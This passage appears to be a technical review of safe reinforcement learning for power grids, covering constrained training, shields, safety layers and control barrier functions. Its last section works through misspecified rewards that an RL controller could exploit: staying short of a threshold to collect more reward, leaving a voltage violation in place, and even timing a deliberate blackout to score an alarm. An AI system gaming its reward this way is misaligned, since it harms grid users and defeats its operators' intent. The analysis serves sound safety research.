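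A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. For a single interval, this is the same as limiting the expected number of violations, because the average of a yes-or-no event is its probability. Over longer periods the two limits differ. If violations occur independently in 0.1% of intervals, about one day in four will contain at least one, assuming 288 intervals per day. A chance constraint that requires 99.9% of days to be free of violations is far stricter, allowing an average of one bad day in nearly three years, but it doesn't limit the number or severity of violations on that day.

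Training can also constrain the tail of the cost distribution. *WCSAC* introduces a variant of SAC that limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A policy that causes one violation every day has the same average as one that causes none for 99 days and 100 on the next, but over the worst 1% of days the first averages one violation and the second 100. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies a related idea to local grids, using a learning method that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean.

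| Constraint | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | Violations in at most 0.1% of intervals on average | About 105 intervals a year, of any size and at any time |
| Chance constraint | At least 99.9% of days free of violations | About one bad day in 1,000, however bad |
| Tail constraint | A cap on average cost over the worst 1% of days | Single days worse than that average |
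| Hard constraint | No violation in any interval | Nothing, provided that the model of the grid is right |

In theory, a budget of zero turns an expected-cost constraint into a hard one, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations essentially never happen. This works less well in training, because J_c − d is then never negative, so λ can never fall. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, also point out that as violations become rare, a policy has fewer examples left to learn from when it needs to eliminate the last of them.

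Hao and colleagues also distinguish being within the limits from being able to stay there. A local grid may have acceptable voltages at five in the afternoon only because a battery is supporting them. If the battery will be empty at seven, when demand peaks, the voltages will then violate the limits, even though the measured violation at five is zero.

Hao and colleagues' remedy is a learned function F that scores the risk of future violations. In its simplest form, F equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation ten steps away gives 0.90, one a hundred steps away gives 0.37, and a policy that never breaks a limit gives zero. F therefore gives the policy a training signal before a violation occurs. Hao and colleagues prove that their updates can improve the reward and reduce this risk at the same time, but the proof assumes exact gradients,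 which real training only estimates. They tested the method on emergency braking and four other control problems, none of which involved a power grid.

### Recent experiments with constrained RL

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, compared ordinary SAC with its Lagrangian version on a 13-node feeder with solar panels, capacitors and batteries. They tested both policies on the same 50 days of 24 steps each, with voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. With the Lagrangian version, about 185 of 45,600 voltage readings (0.41%) were outside the limits, compared with about 222 (0.49%) for ordinary SAC.

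However, its worst reading was further from nominal, at 0.0605 p.u. instead of 0.0576, and its losses were 8% higher. An expected-cost constraint can improve the average while the worst case deteriorates. The test used a single random seed, so a difference of 37 readings may be due to chance.

Akter and Nazaripouya's own method adds a correction step during training. Before each action takes effect, a load flow program predicts the resulting voltages. If any would be out of range, a program that imitates an operator's reasoning switches capacitors or adjusts batteries until the violation disappears or it runs out of attempts. The policy then learns from both the rejected action and the corrected one. When tested with the correction step turned off, the policy had no violations and the lowest losses of all the methods compared.

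This is a good result, but the test was short. A policy with an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a limit at each step would complete 1,200 steps without a violation about 30% of the time. The low violation rate during training also came from the correction step, a kind of run-time check, so it is weak evidence of how safe the policy is on its own.

*RL2Grid* (2025) is the most demanding public test of constrained RL for grids. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues designed the benchmark with staff from the transmission operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany). A policy must run a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps, and in many of the tasks lines fail or go out for maintenance. The policy's survival rate is the share of the month that passes before demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off.

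There are 32 tasks with topology actions, and each has two constrained versions, 64 in all. One version counts steps with unmet demand or a disconnected part of the grid. Marchesini and colleagues describe this as a hard limit in real operation, which they write as a cumulative constraint with a budget of zero because popular algorithms need that form. The other version adds one to the cost for every overloaded line at every step, and for every line that the simulator has disconnected after more than two steps of overload. It allows a fixed total. (The appendix lists budgets of 50 for unmet demand and zero for overloads. These are probably swapped, because a run ends at the first unmet demand and its cost could never reach 50.)

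Marchesini and colleagues tried a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on their smallest grid, which has 14 substations and, at the easiest level, 50 permitted actions. This version failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded its budgets. Its overloads were worse than those of policies trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suggest this may be because the constrained task is hard to learn.

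Ordinary PPO kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. When Marchesini and colleagues added a hand-written rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity, that rose to 99%. The rule helped far more than the constraint did. On a grid with 36 substations and random line failures, no method kept the grid running for more than 29% of the month, even with such rules.

Marchesini and colleagues tested only one constrained algorithm, with at most 48 hours of computing per run, so better methods may do well on these tasks. But their results show that writing a limit into the training problem does not make the trained policy respect it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian policy for a simulated quadrotor also broke hard limits, up to 35.4% of the time, while a version with a run-time override never did. *CSPO* (2026) describes a common refinement, the augmented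 Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for violations. In deep RL, this method can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate, and it often needs careful tuning for each task.

### Policies whose form guarantees stability

A guarantee can also come from the form of the policy. This works best for small, local controllers such as those in inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. An inverter with a local volt-VAR rule measures the voltage where it is connected, absorbs reactive power if the voltage is high and injects it if the voltage is low. It doesn't need to communicate with other devices.

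Such a rule can overcorrect. Suppose a node's voltage would be 0.020 p.u. too high without control, and the rule corrects by 1.5 times the measured deviation. It first lowers the voltage by 0.030, leaving it 0.010 too low. It then replaces that correction with a rise of 0.015, which puts the voltage 0.035 too high. The voltage next falls to about 0.033 too low, and the swings keep growing. If the rule corrects by only half the deviation, the voltage settles, but at 0.013 above nominal.

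Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, avoid this trade-off by moving gradually. If q is an inverter's present reactive power and φ(v) is the output of a learned curve at voltage v, the next value is

q + ε(φ(v) − q)

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, the steep rule in the example no longer swings out of control, and the voltage settles at 0.008 above nominal. That is closer than the gentle rule could bring it.

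The curve that sets each inverter's reactive power from its local voltage must have a bounded slope, never rise as voltage rises, and keep its output within the inverter's capacity. Yuan and colleagues use a small neural network built so that the curve always meets these conditions. To train it, they solve an optimisation problem for many combinations of demand and solar output, then fit each inverter's curve to the solutions. Because these solutions are calculated, training requires no experiments on the grid.

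With a suitable ε, the inverters together provably settle at a single operating point from any starting point, without exceeding their capacities. The proof uses a linear approximation of the load flow equations and assumes that demand and solar output stay constant while the inverters settle. AC simulations on a 37-node network supported the result.

These proofs cover stability, but the inverters may still settle at voltages outside the limits. Yuan and colleagues note that local rules can fail to bring voltages into range even when the network as a whole has enough generation resources to do so. Related methods use Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from a safe state and must shrink at every step. Su and colleagues write that few power-system studies use these methods, because someone must first find a suitable function and the methods work poorly with several complex constraints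 at once.

### Learning that only tunes a standard rule

The most cautious approach does not deploy the neural network on the grid. IEEE Standard 1547, a technical standard for connecting small generators to the grid, describes a volt-VAR curve that any engineer can read. Within a dead band around a central voltage, the inverter neither supplies nor absorbs reactive power. Outside this band, its reactive power changes linearly with voltage until it reaches a maximum.

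Four numbers define the curve. Gupta, Kekatos and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning*, list the ranges that the standard allows:

- The central voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u.
- The dead band extends up to 0.03 p.u. on each side.
- The maximum is reached between 0.02 p.u. beyond the edge of the dead band and 0.18 p.u. from the centre.
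- The maximum reactive power is no more than the inverter can supply.

If the centre is 1.00 p.u., the dead band ends 0.02 above it and the maximum is reached 0.08 above it, an inverter that measures 1.05 p.u. is halfway along the slope and absorbs half its maximum reactive power.

Choosing curve settings for many inverters at once is difficult because each inverter changes the voltage that the others measure. Gupta and colleagues build a neural network that models the whole feeder. Its inputs are scenarios for demand and solar output, its weights are the curve settings, and its outputs are the voltages at which the inverters settle. Training adjusts the settings to bring those voltages close to 1 p.u. on average. After each adjustment, the procedure moves any setting outside its permitted range back into it.

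The procedure also enforces a stability condition. For a single inverter, the slope of the curve times the effect of reactive power on voltage must be less than one, which prevents the growing swings in the earlier example. For several inverters, the condition limits all the slopes together. The utility sends new settings to the inverters about every two hours, and each inverter follows its curve independently between updates.

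The controller learns entirely on a computer, so it never acts on the grid half-trained. The utility can also check it before use by comparing four numbers per inverter with the standard and testing the slopes for stability. This solves the problem of controllers that nobody can check by reading their rules. However, the trained controller can never do better than the best curve of the prescribed shape, and each inverter still responds only to its own voltage.

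The stability guarantee again depends on a linear model of the feeder, so the utility must know its network reasonably well. Like Yuan and colleagues' method, this one does not guarantee that voltages stay within limits. Training minimises the average distance from 1 p.u. over the chosen scenarios, so a few nodes may be out of range in some of them. Gupta and colleagues mention an extension that adds chance constraints on the voltage range. If demand or sunshine over the next two hours differs from all the scenarios, the inverters should still settle, but possibly at voltages outside the operator's limits.

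## How can a check at run time block an unsafe action?

Training can make violations rare, but a trained policy may still choose an unsafe action in conditions that were rare in simulation. A shield is a check outside the policy that tests each proposed action and blocks or changes any that would break a limit. The shield works the same way however the policy reached its decision, so engineers can analyse the shield even when they cannot interpret the policy.

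The check runs every time the controller acts:

1. The policy receives the latest measurements and proposes an action.
2. A model of the grid predicts the state that the action would produce.
3. The shield compares this prediction with the operating limits, then accepts the action, changes it or replaces it.
4. If the shield finds no acceptable action, or cannot make a prediction, a fallback takes over.

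The fallback is usually simple, such as keeping the present settings or returning control to a conventional program, but it also needs checking. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a home energy system with a battery, an electric car charger and a shield that keeps the power drawn from the grid within the connection's limit. If the learned controller proposes an action too far from any permitted one, the battery switches to a standard mode that serves the home's own consumption. The shield then recalculates how fast the car may charge, because a fallback that simply set charging to the maximum could trip the home's main circuit breaker.

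### Shields for switching actions

A line is either in service or out of service, so a shield must accept a switching action or choose another, because it cannot make the action slightly smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two arrangements. A shield placed before the policy removes the unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. A shield placed after the policy replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The policy can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. An advantage of placing the shield after the policy is that it works with a policy that is already trained.

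Their shield accounts for what could happen beyond the next step. In one example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank through a valve. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank can't overflow within one second, but it could within three, when up to six litres may have flowed in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

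Alshiekh and colleagues find such rules by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst inflow and outflow that the model allows. The shield permits only actions that leave the controller able to avoid violations forever. The game for even this small tank has 602 states, and one for a power grid would have far more.

Grid shields often simulate a single step. Many researchers test them in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) explains that Grid2Op has a function that predicts the result of an action one step ahead, much as human operators test a remedy before using it. Simulating every switching action would take too long, so a policy can first narrow the search to a few candidates.

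The controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates the policy's ten highest-ranked actions, with the grid intact and after single-line failures, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case line loading. If all ten would lead to an overload after some failure, it drops the failure test and picks the best action for the intact grid. This fallback is sensible, but it gives up N-1 security when the grid is under the most strain. The test also leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade of failures within three steps. The controller therefore enforces something weaker than N-1 security, even when its simulations are accurate.

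### A comparison of learning with and without a shield

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) compared several combinations of learning and shielding in Grid2Op. The controllers could either do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its capacity, the shield blocked the action and the controller did nothing. In the hierarchical versions, an upper policy chose a goal for the network's layout and a lower layer carried it out.

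Malik trained the policies on a grid with 14 substations and also ran them on a larger grid without retraining. Each run ended after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the average peak line loading.

| Controller | Small grid, normal conditions | Small grid, forced line outages | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 164 steps, 92% | 50 steps, 121% | 200 steps, 88% |
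| Shield alone | 102 steps, 96% | Not reported | 200 steps, 91% |
| RL with shield | 188 steps, 89% | 158 steps, 114% | Not reported |
| Hierarchical RL alone | Not reported | Not reported | 200 steps, 98% |
| Hierarchical RL with shield | Not reported | 200 steps, 85% | 200 steps, 87% |

"Shield alone" means that the shield filtered random actions, although Malik in one place describes it as an ordinary RL policy with a shield. In normal conditions it lasted only 102 steps, which makes sense because a shield can reject harmful actions, but random selection seldom picks a useful one. RL alone did better, and RL with the shield did best.

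During line outages, the shield helped ordinary RL survive three times as long, but peak loading still averaged 114%. Malik describes the shield as enforcing a hard limit, but a hard limit would have kept every line below 98%. Loading probably went higher because the shield's fallback, after vetoing an action, is to do nothing. When an outage has already overloaded the remaining lines, doing nothing leaves them overloaded.

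The hierarchical controller with a shield survived every step of the outage test at a peak of 85%. Its shield blocked only one action in every four runs, compared with about 24 per run for ordinary RL. The policy therefore avoided nearly all the dangerous actions by itself. Malik did not report an outage test of the hierarchical policy without the shield, so it is unclear how much the shield contributed.

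On the large grid, the shield lowered the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 98% to 87%, but ordinary RL peaked at 88% without one. This weakens Malik's conclusion that ordinary RL is "insufficient for safety-critical grid control". All four controllers tested on this grid survived to the end, so the test was too easy to show differences in survival.

These results are preliminary, with only 20 to 30 runs per test on the small grid. The 200 five-minute steps cover less than 17 hours, whereas the RL2Grid benchmark runs for a month. The shield also made its predictions with the simulator's own model, an advantage that no controller has on a real grid. The paper is inconsistent about whether the shield replaces a blocked action with no action or with the nearest safe one, and it still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

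### Safety layers for continuous actions

Reactive power can take any value within a device's capacity, so a shield can reduce a proposed change instead of rejecting it. Su and colleagues consider voltage control well suited to such methods because the problem has a simple mathematical form. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, call this kind of shield a safety layer. It looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

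minimise ½‖a − a₀‖²
subject to c + g·a ≤ C

Here a₀ is the action that the policy proposes and a is the action that the controller carries out. The present value of the limited quantity is c, and its limit is C. The vector g gives the predicted change in that quantity for each unit of action. With a single limit, the solution is

λ = max(0, (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g))
a = a₀ − λg

If the proposal respects the limit, λ is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

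Suppose the voltage at a node is 1.046 p.u. and the limit is 1.05. The model predicts that each additional MVAr, the unit of reactive power, raises the voltage by 0.02 p.u. The policy proposes adding 0.5 MVAr, which would raise the voltage to 1.056, or 0.006 above the limit. λ is therefore 0.006 / 0.02² = 15, and the layer cuts the action to 0.5 − 15 × 0.02 = 0.2 MVAr, which brings the predicted voltage to exactly 1.05.

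With several devices, the formula makes the largest cuts where they have the most effect. If a second inverter raises the same voltage by 0.01 p.u. per MVAr, and the policy proposes 0.3 MVAr from the first and 0.2 MVAr from the second, the predicted voltage is 1.054 p.u. The layer cuts the first by 0.16 MVAr and the second by 0.08 MVAr, which again brings the predicted voltage to 1.05 p.u.

The result depends on the accuracy of g. If each MVAr actually raises the voltage by 0.03 p.u., the permitted 0.2 MVAr from the single inverter gives 1.052 and breaks the limit. Engineers can guard against this by calculating with the largest effect they consider plausible. At 0.03 p.u. per MVAr, the layer allows only 0.004 / 0.03 = 0.13 MVAr. If the original estimate was correct, the voltage reaches only about 1.049, and the layer has unnecessarily blocked a third of the 0.2 MVAr that the limit allowed.

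Researchers have calculated such margins by comparing a fast approximate model with a fuller one. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) estimates a voltage error of about 0.01 p.u. and narrows the permitted range to 0.9604–1.0396 p.u. Simulated voltages then stayed within the original limits. If those limits were 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., the margin removed about a fifth of the range. For line flows, *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) recommends a margin of 10.24 MW, based on 200 simulated changes in generation. These margins may not cover the further errors that arise on a live grid, such as faulty measurements.

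Dalal and colleagues learned g from random actions, using a small neural network. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a boundary. The layer began correcting actions a short distance before the true boundary, to leave room for stopping. In ten training runs per task, no controller with the layer crossed the true boundary. The team also tried reward penalties that started at six different distances from the boundary, but none of them prevented crossings.

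The short formula assumes at most one limit matters at a time. On a local grid, several nodes often approach their voltage limits together, and correcting one may not keep the others within their limits. *SAVER* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) therefore solves the full problem numerically, with an upper and lower limit for every node. Its model is linear in the inverters' reactive power.

The test used a simulated 13-node feeder with demand data from California and allowed voltages to deviate by up to 5%. The controller acted every six seconds, and a full load flow calculation gave the resulting voltages.

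| Controller | Voltages outside limits | Average reactive power | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 9.96% | 1.97 kVAr | 9 ms |
| RL alone | 10.82% | 1.54 kVAr | 9 ms |
| RL with safety layer | 0.01% | 1.83 kVAr | 19 ms |

This is stronger evidence for shielding than Malik's study because the policy was the same with and without the layer, and the layer removed nearly all the violations. The layer increased reactive power use by 19%, but the extra computing time hardly matters when the controller acts every six seconds.

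The 0.01% amounts to one or two of the 14,420 test cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that in these cases the linear model was inaccurate, or no permitted reactive power setting could have corrected the voltage. They say the layer guarantees safe voltages, but the guarantee applies to the linear model, and they leave it to future work to add a margin for that model's errors.

### Control barrier functions

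Frequency keeps moving after a disturbance, so a controller that waits until it reaches the limit may react too late. A control barrier function limits how fast a quantity may approach its limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the general method. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is positive within the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In a common version, the controller may take only actions for which

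dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant.

Suppose h is how far the frequency is above its lower limit, and α is 2 per second. When the frequency is 0.06 Hz above the limit, it may fall by at most 0.12 Hz per second. At 0.01 Hz above, it may fall by at most 0.02 Hz per second, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If noise or a modelling error pushes it below the limit, h is negative and the condition requires the frequency to rise again.

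A filter based on this condition changes the proposed action only as much as needed to meet the condition. The calculation is therefore the same kind as in a safety layer, but with a limit on how fast the system can approach the edge of its safe range.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, put such filters on the inverters of a simulated 39-node transmission grid. Each filter uses only the local frequency and its rate of change, so the inverters don't need to communicate with each other. The filters supplement a conventional frequency rule rather than a learned policy, but Ames and colleagues' method can correct the output of either.

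The test suddenly increased demand by 300, 150 and 75 MW at three nodes. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 Hz below nominal, the limit Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese had set, but with the filters it stayed within the limit at every inverter. When the simulation also capped the inverters' power at its maximum, two filters required more power than was available, and the frequency at one of their nodes violated the limit. No violations occurred with filter time constants of up to about 0.012 seconds, but they appeared with slower filters and grew as the time constant increased.

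Ames and colleagues describe a way to account for limited power. Engineers first choose a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard in a car. They then define h as the smallest distance to the limit that the system would reach if the manoeuvre started now. While h is positive, the backup can still prevent a violation, so the filter never lets the system enter a state where the backup would fail. Calculating h requires predicting the whole manoeuvre, which becomes difficult for a large system.

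### When no safe action exists

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always has a safe action available if its model is correct and the system starts in a state from which it can be kept safe. On a grid, a storm that takes out two lines at once may break these conditions, because a model built for N-1 security covers only single failures.

When no safe action is available, a shield can look for the least harmful one. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) let their barrier filter break a limit at a high penalty, so that it exceeds the limit as little as possible. They tested it on a 39-node grid with voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. and restricted how far the filter could move the generators' voltage set points.

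When demand rose by 15% in one second, the filter improved the worst value of h by a factor of 5.6. By the formula for h, this corresponds to a lowest voltage of about 0.92 p.u. instead of 0.84. When demand rose by 20% over two seconds, the grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With the filter, it did not collapse during the 3.8-second simulation, although its voltage still went outside the limits.

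Using a filter that allows some violations is much better than doing nothing, but it no longer guarantees that the grid stays within safe limits. A control room would need an alarm when the filter starts to allow violations, because the operators may have remedies that the filter lacks, such as disconnecting customers.

### Trouble that comes later

A one-step check can approve an action that causes a violation several steps later. In the earlier battery example, each discharge looks safe when the check covers only the next five minutes. Malik acknowledges the same weakness in the Grid2Op shield and suggests simulating several steps ahead, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

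Another solution is to do the long-term analysis in advance. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) does this with a robust controlled-invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one available action keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance up to an assumed size. Checking one step ahead is then enough, because the next state will also have a safe action. The paper's filter is a closed-form formula, so it needs no optimisation while the controller runs. In simulations of a nine-node grid, the learned controller cost less to run than a conventional robust controller with the same guarantee.

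The size of real grids makes this difficult. Albustami and colleagues also verify their filter in advance by calculating every state that the grid could reach. For the frequency of the 39-node grid, this took about eight minutes and covered 2.5 seconds with a 2% rise in demand and a 1% forecast error. On a 140-node grid, even preparing the formulas for the voltage filter took too long to be practical. The filter itself was also sometimes too slow. In the 15% test, it averaged 7 ms per step but took up to 38 ms, over the 20 ms limit.

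### Too much caution

A shield that blocks safe actions wastes part of the grid's capacity and may block a remedy the grid needs. Alshiekh and colleagues address this by proving that their shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with its model could then lead to a violation. But a vague model is consistent with many behaviours. The water tank shield must guard against an inflow of two litres per second with no outflow, even if this never happens in practice. A more precise model therefore lets the shield allow more actions.

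A policy trained behind a shield need not learn less, even though it never tries the blocked actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the shield prevents every violation and is otherwise as permissive as possible, standard RL methods that converge without it also converge behind it, and they reach the best policy that respects the limits. A shield with a margin does not meet this condition. In the voltage example, the layer with the margin blocks everything above 0.13 MVAr, so if 0.2 MVAr is safe and useful, the policy can never use it.

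### Dependence on the shield

A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. In the voltage example, the shield reduces every proposal above 0.2 MVAr to 0.2 MVAr. If training credits the resulting reward to the original proposal, 0.5 MVAr earns the same reward as 0.2 MVAr. Training then does not favour the safe value, and if someone switches the shield off, the policy may send the full 0.5 MVAr to the grid.

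Training can instead penalise each proposal that the shield changes. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training in either case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests reducing the policy's dependence on the shield by applying it with a probability that falls during training, so the policy gradually experiences the consequences of its mistakes. For a power grid, this would have to happen in a simulator.

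A learned controller does not always come to depend on these corrections. Dalal and colleagues found that the layer had to correct their spaceship controller less and less often during training. Akter and Nazaripouya's voltage policy also did well without its correction step.

Operators can also count the shield's corrections. In Malik's outage test, the shield vetoed about 15% of the steps that ordinary RL survived, a sign that the policy relied heavily on it. Such a policy is especially risky when the shield stops working. A grid shield needs an estimate of the grid's current state, which may be missing during an EMS failure. If the shield cannot make a prediction, the controller should treat the check as failed and use its fallback rather than send the policy's action unchecked.

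## How can a grid controller's reward ask for the wrong thing?

A shield can stop a policy from breaking a limit, but the reward determines which actions the policy proposes. A reward is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently than its designers would. Designers of grid controllers often publish their reward formulas, so anyone can look for misspecification by calculating and comparing the scores of two outcomes.

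### The Jiangsu formula

The reward that Diao and colleagues used to train the Jiangsu voltage controller has four cases, where ΔL is the change in losses caused by the controller:

- Any limit broken: −(overload)/10 − (voltage violation)/100
- No limit broken, losses lower: 50 − 1000 × ΔL
- No limit broken, losses higher by 2% or more: −100
- No limit broken, anything else: −1 − 50 × ΔL

The voltage violation is the sum of (V − 1.07)(V − 0.97) over all nodes whose voltage V is outside the permitted range of 0.97 to 1.07 p.u. Outside that range, both factors have the same sign, so the product is positive and the penalty grows with the violation, as it should. The overload is the sum of the squares of the amounts by which lines exceed their ratings.

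The paper doesn't give the units. Its 2% threshold implies that ΔL is a relative change, so a 1% rise is 0.01. Voltages could be in per unit or kilovolts, so the table covers both, assuming a nominal voltage of 220 kV and line flows in MVA.

| Outcome | Score with voltages in p.u. | Score with voltages in kV |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, losses 1% lower | 60 | 60 |
| One node at 1.08 p.u. | −0.00001 | −0.53 |
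| No violation, losses 1% higher | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| One node at 1.20 p.u. | −0.0003 | −14.5 |
| One line 30 MVA over its rating | −90 | −90 |
| No violation, losses 2% higher | −100 | −100 |

With either unit, a state with a node at 1.08 p.u. scores better than one that respects every limit but has 1% higher losses. If the state within limits has 2% higher losses, even a state with a node at 1.20 p.u. or a badly overloaded line scores better than it does. Diao and colleagues describe the limits as constraints, so the state that respects them should score better in each case.

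These scores are calculated from the published formula, and nobody has reported the Jiangsu controller failing in this way. The controller can still do well because a state with no violation and lower losses scores above 50, while any state with a violation scores below zero. Training therefore favours clearing the violation whenever the controller can also cut losses. It apparently could in most cases, since it cleared nearly all violations and reduced losses on average.

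The faulty ranking matters when every way of clearing a violation raises losses, which could happen when voltages are too high. A line must carry more current to deliver the same power at a lower voltage, and losses grow with the square of the current. Lowering the voltage everywhere from 1.08 to 1.07 p.u. would raise these losses by about 1.9%, just short of the point where the score drops to −100. A controller that could only lower all voltages together would score better by leaving the violation in place.

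If the published description is complete, the rule for ending a training run could also let the controller earn more by staying just short of its target. The controller can make several attempts on one snapshot of the grid and earns a reward for each. The run ends when no violation remains and losses have fallen by a threshold such as 0.5%. An action that cuts losses by 3.6% earns 86 points and ends the run. Two attempts that each leave losses 0.4% below the starting level earn 54 points each, or about 107 in total after discounting. The average loss reduction of 3.6% suggests that the controller did not learn to stay below the threshold.

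### A cost missing from the reward

A reward can also rank outcomes wrongly because it leaves something out. Shi and colleagues, working with ISO New England, trained voltage controllers for a synthetic 200-node grid with 17 tap-changing transformers. The basic reward depended only on voltages, so it did not penalize the controller for changing the taps on more transformers. One controller changed the taps on all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases.

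The team then added a term ε × N to the reward, where N is the number of transformers left unchanged and ε is a weight. The table gives the average number of transformers moved per case, calculated from the published counts. Brackets show the number of cases in which all 17 moved.

| Controller | ε = 0 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 (2,605) | 10.6 (0) | 5.5 or fewer (0) |
| 2 | 16.0 (2,174) | 12.1 (0) | 11.0 (0) |
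| 3 | 15.2 (490) | 14.4 (0) | 10.2 (0) |

The new reward term clearly helped, but its effect varied widely among the three controllers. At ε = 2, the first moved about a third fewer transformers, while the third moved only about 5% fewer. Without the term, the controllers differed fivefold in how often they moved every transformer, so when a reward ignores equipment wear, the amount of wear depends on chance differences in training.

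The improved reward still only approximates wear. It counts a transformer that moves one tap step the same as one that moves ten. It also gives points for unchanged transformers when voltages are out of range. At ε = 3, moving all 17 forfeits 51 points, so if clearing a violation earned less than that, the controller would score better by leaving it. This was probably not a danger here, because the best score in another test on the same grid was 400. Shi and colleagues write that voltage control stayed reliable, but do not report the number of violations at each weight.

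The 14-node controller in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* was wasteful in the same way when it reset all five generators twice in its early attempt.

### Scores in the grid-control competitions

The most open record of grid rewards comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions started by the French operator RTE in which entrants' programs control a simulated grid. The first competition scored entrants by adding up the spare capacity of all lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula, in which a line within its rating earns one minus the square of its loading and an overloaded line earns zero.

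Suppose two lines are each at 95% of their ratings and score about 0.10 each, or 0.20 together. If a switching action shifts power so that one line is at 60% and the other at 120%, they score 0.64 and zero. The total is about three times as high, even though one line is now overloaded. A related flaw, which Marot and colleagues point out, is that the score gives a policy nothing to learn from once a line is overloaded, because loadings of 101% and 150% both score zero.

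The competition's other rules partly corrected this. The simulator disconnected a line that stayed overloaded, and a cascading failure reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero. One of the teams that completed every test scenario also trained its controller on its own reward, which heavily penalized overloads. The controller ended up acting at only two substations. Marot and colleagues consider this somewhat restrictive and suggest that a looser reward might change it.

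van der Sar and colleagues list several later controllers trained on the formula, including one from 2020 that subtracts 50 times the fraction by which each line is overloaded. With that penalty, the line at 120% in the example above would lower the reward by 10 points, and the two states would rank correctly.

Their list also includes a 2024 controller, LJNAgent, whose reward depends on the highest line loading, ρ. It earns 2 − ρ when ρ is below 95% and 2 − 2ρ otherwise, plus 4 points for doing nothing. If the highest loading is 120%, doing nothing earns 3.6 points, while an action that lowers it to 80% earns only 1.2. If the loading then stays the same and the controller does nothing more, the total from acting is still lower after two steps (6.4 points against 7.2) and becomes higher only after the third (11.6 against 10.8). A policy that accounts for enough future steps should act, especially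 since a blackout subtracts 10 points and ends all later rewards. But the bonus for doing nothing, presumably meant to prevent needless switching, also delays the reward advantage of a necessary action.

In 2021 the organisers added a score for warning a human operator before a failure. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. A controller received 100 points for keeping the grid running throughout a scenario. If the grid failed, the controller could still receive up to 100 points for a well-timed alarm, and it got the maximum if it raised the alarm 35 minutes ahead and named the right area. It lost 200 points if the grid failed without a valid alarm. Each alarm also used up part of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited time.

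These rules could reward a deliberate blackout. Suppose a controller raised an alarm 35 minutes ago and has no budget left for another. If the grid fails now, the alarm earns 100 points. If the grid survives another hour and then fails, the alarm is too old to count and the controller loses 200 points. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, so this 300-point difference changes the total by 90 points. The rest of the score rewarded low operating costs and survival, but one extra hour in a week-long scenario adds little.

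The organisers looked for this behaviour in the failed scenarios of the two best entries and found no sign of it. But both entries relied largely on hand-written rules for their alarms, so they were less likely to exploit the loophole than a policy trained directly on the score.

A high rate of successful warnings can also accompany poor control. In the organisers' experiments with the better of two simple alarm rules, a controller that never acted gave a successful warning in 21 of 24 scenarios, while one that searched for remedies did so in only 13. This is because a grid fails more predictably when the controller does not intervene.

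### Evidence that controllers exploit such flaws

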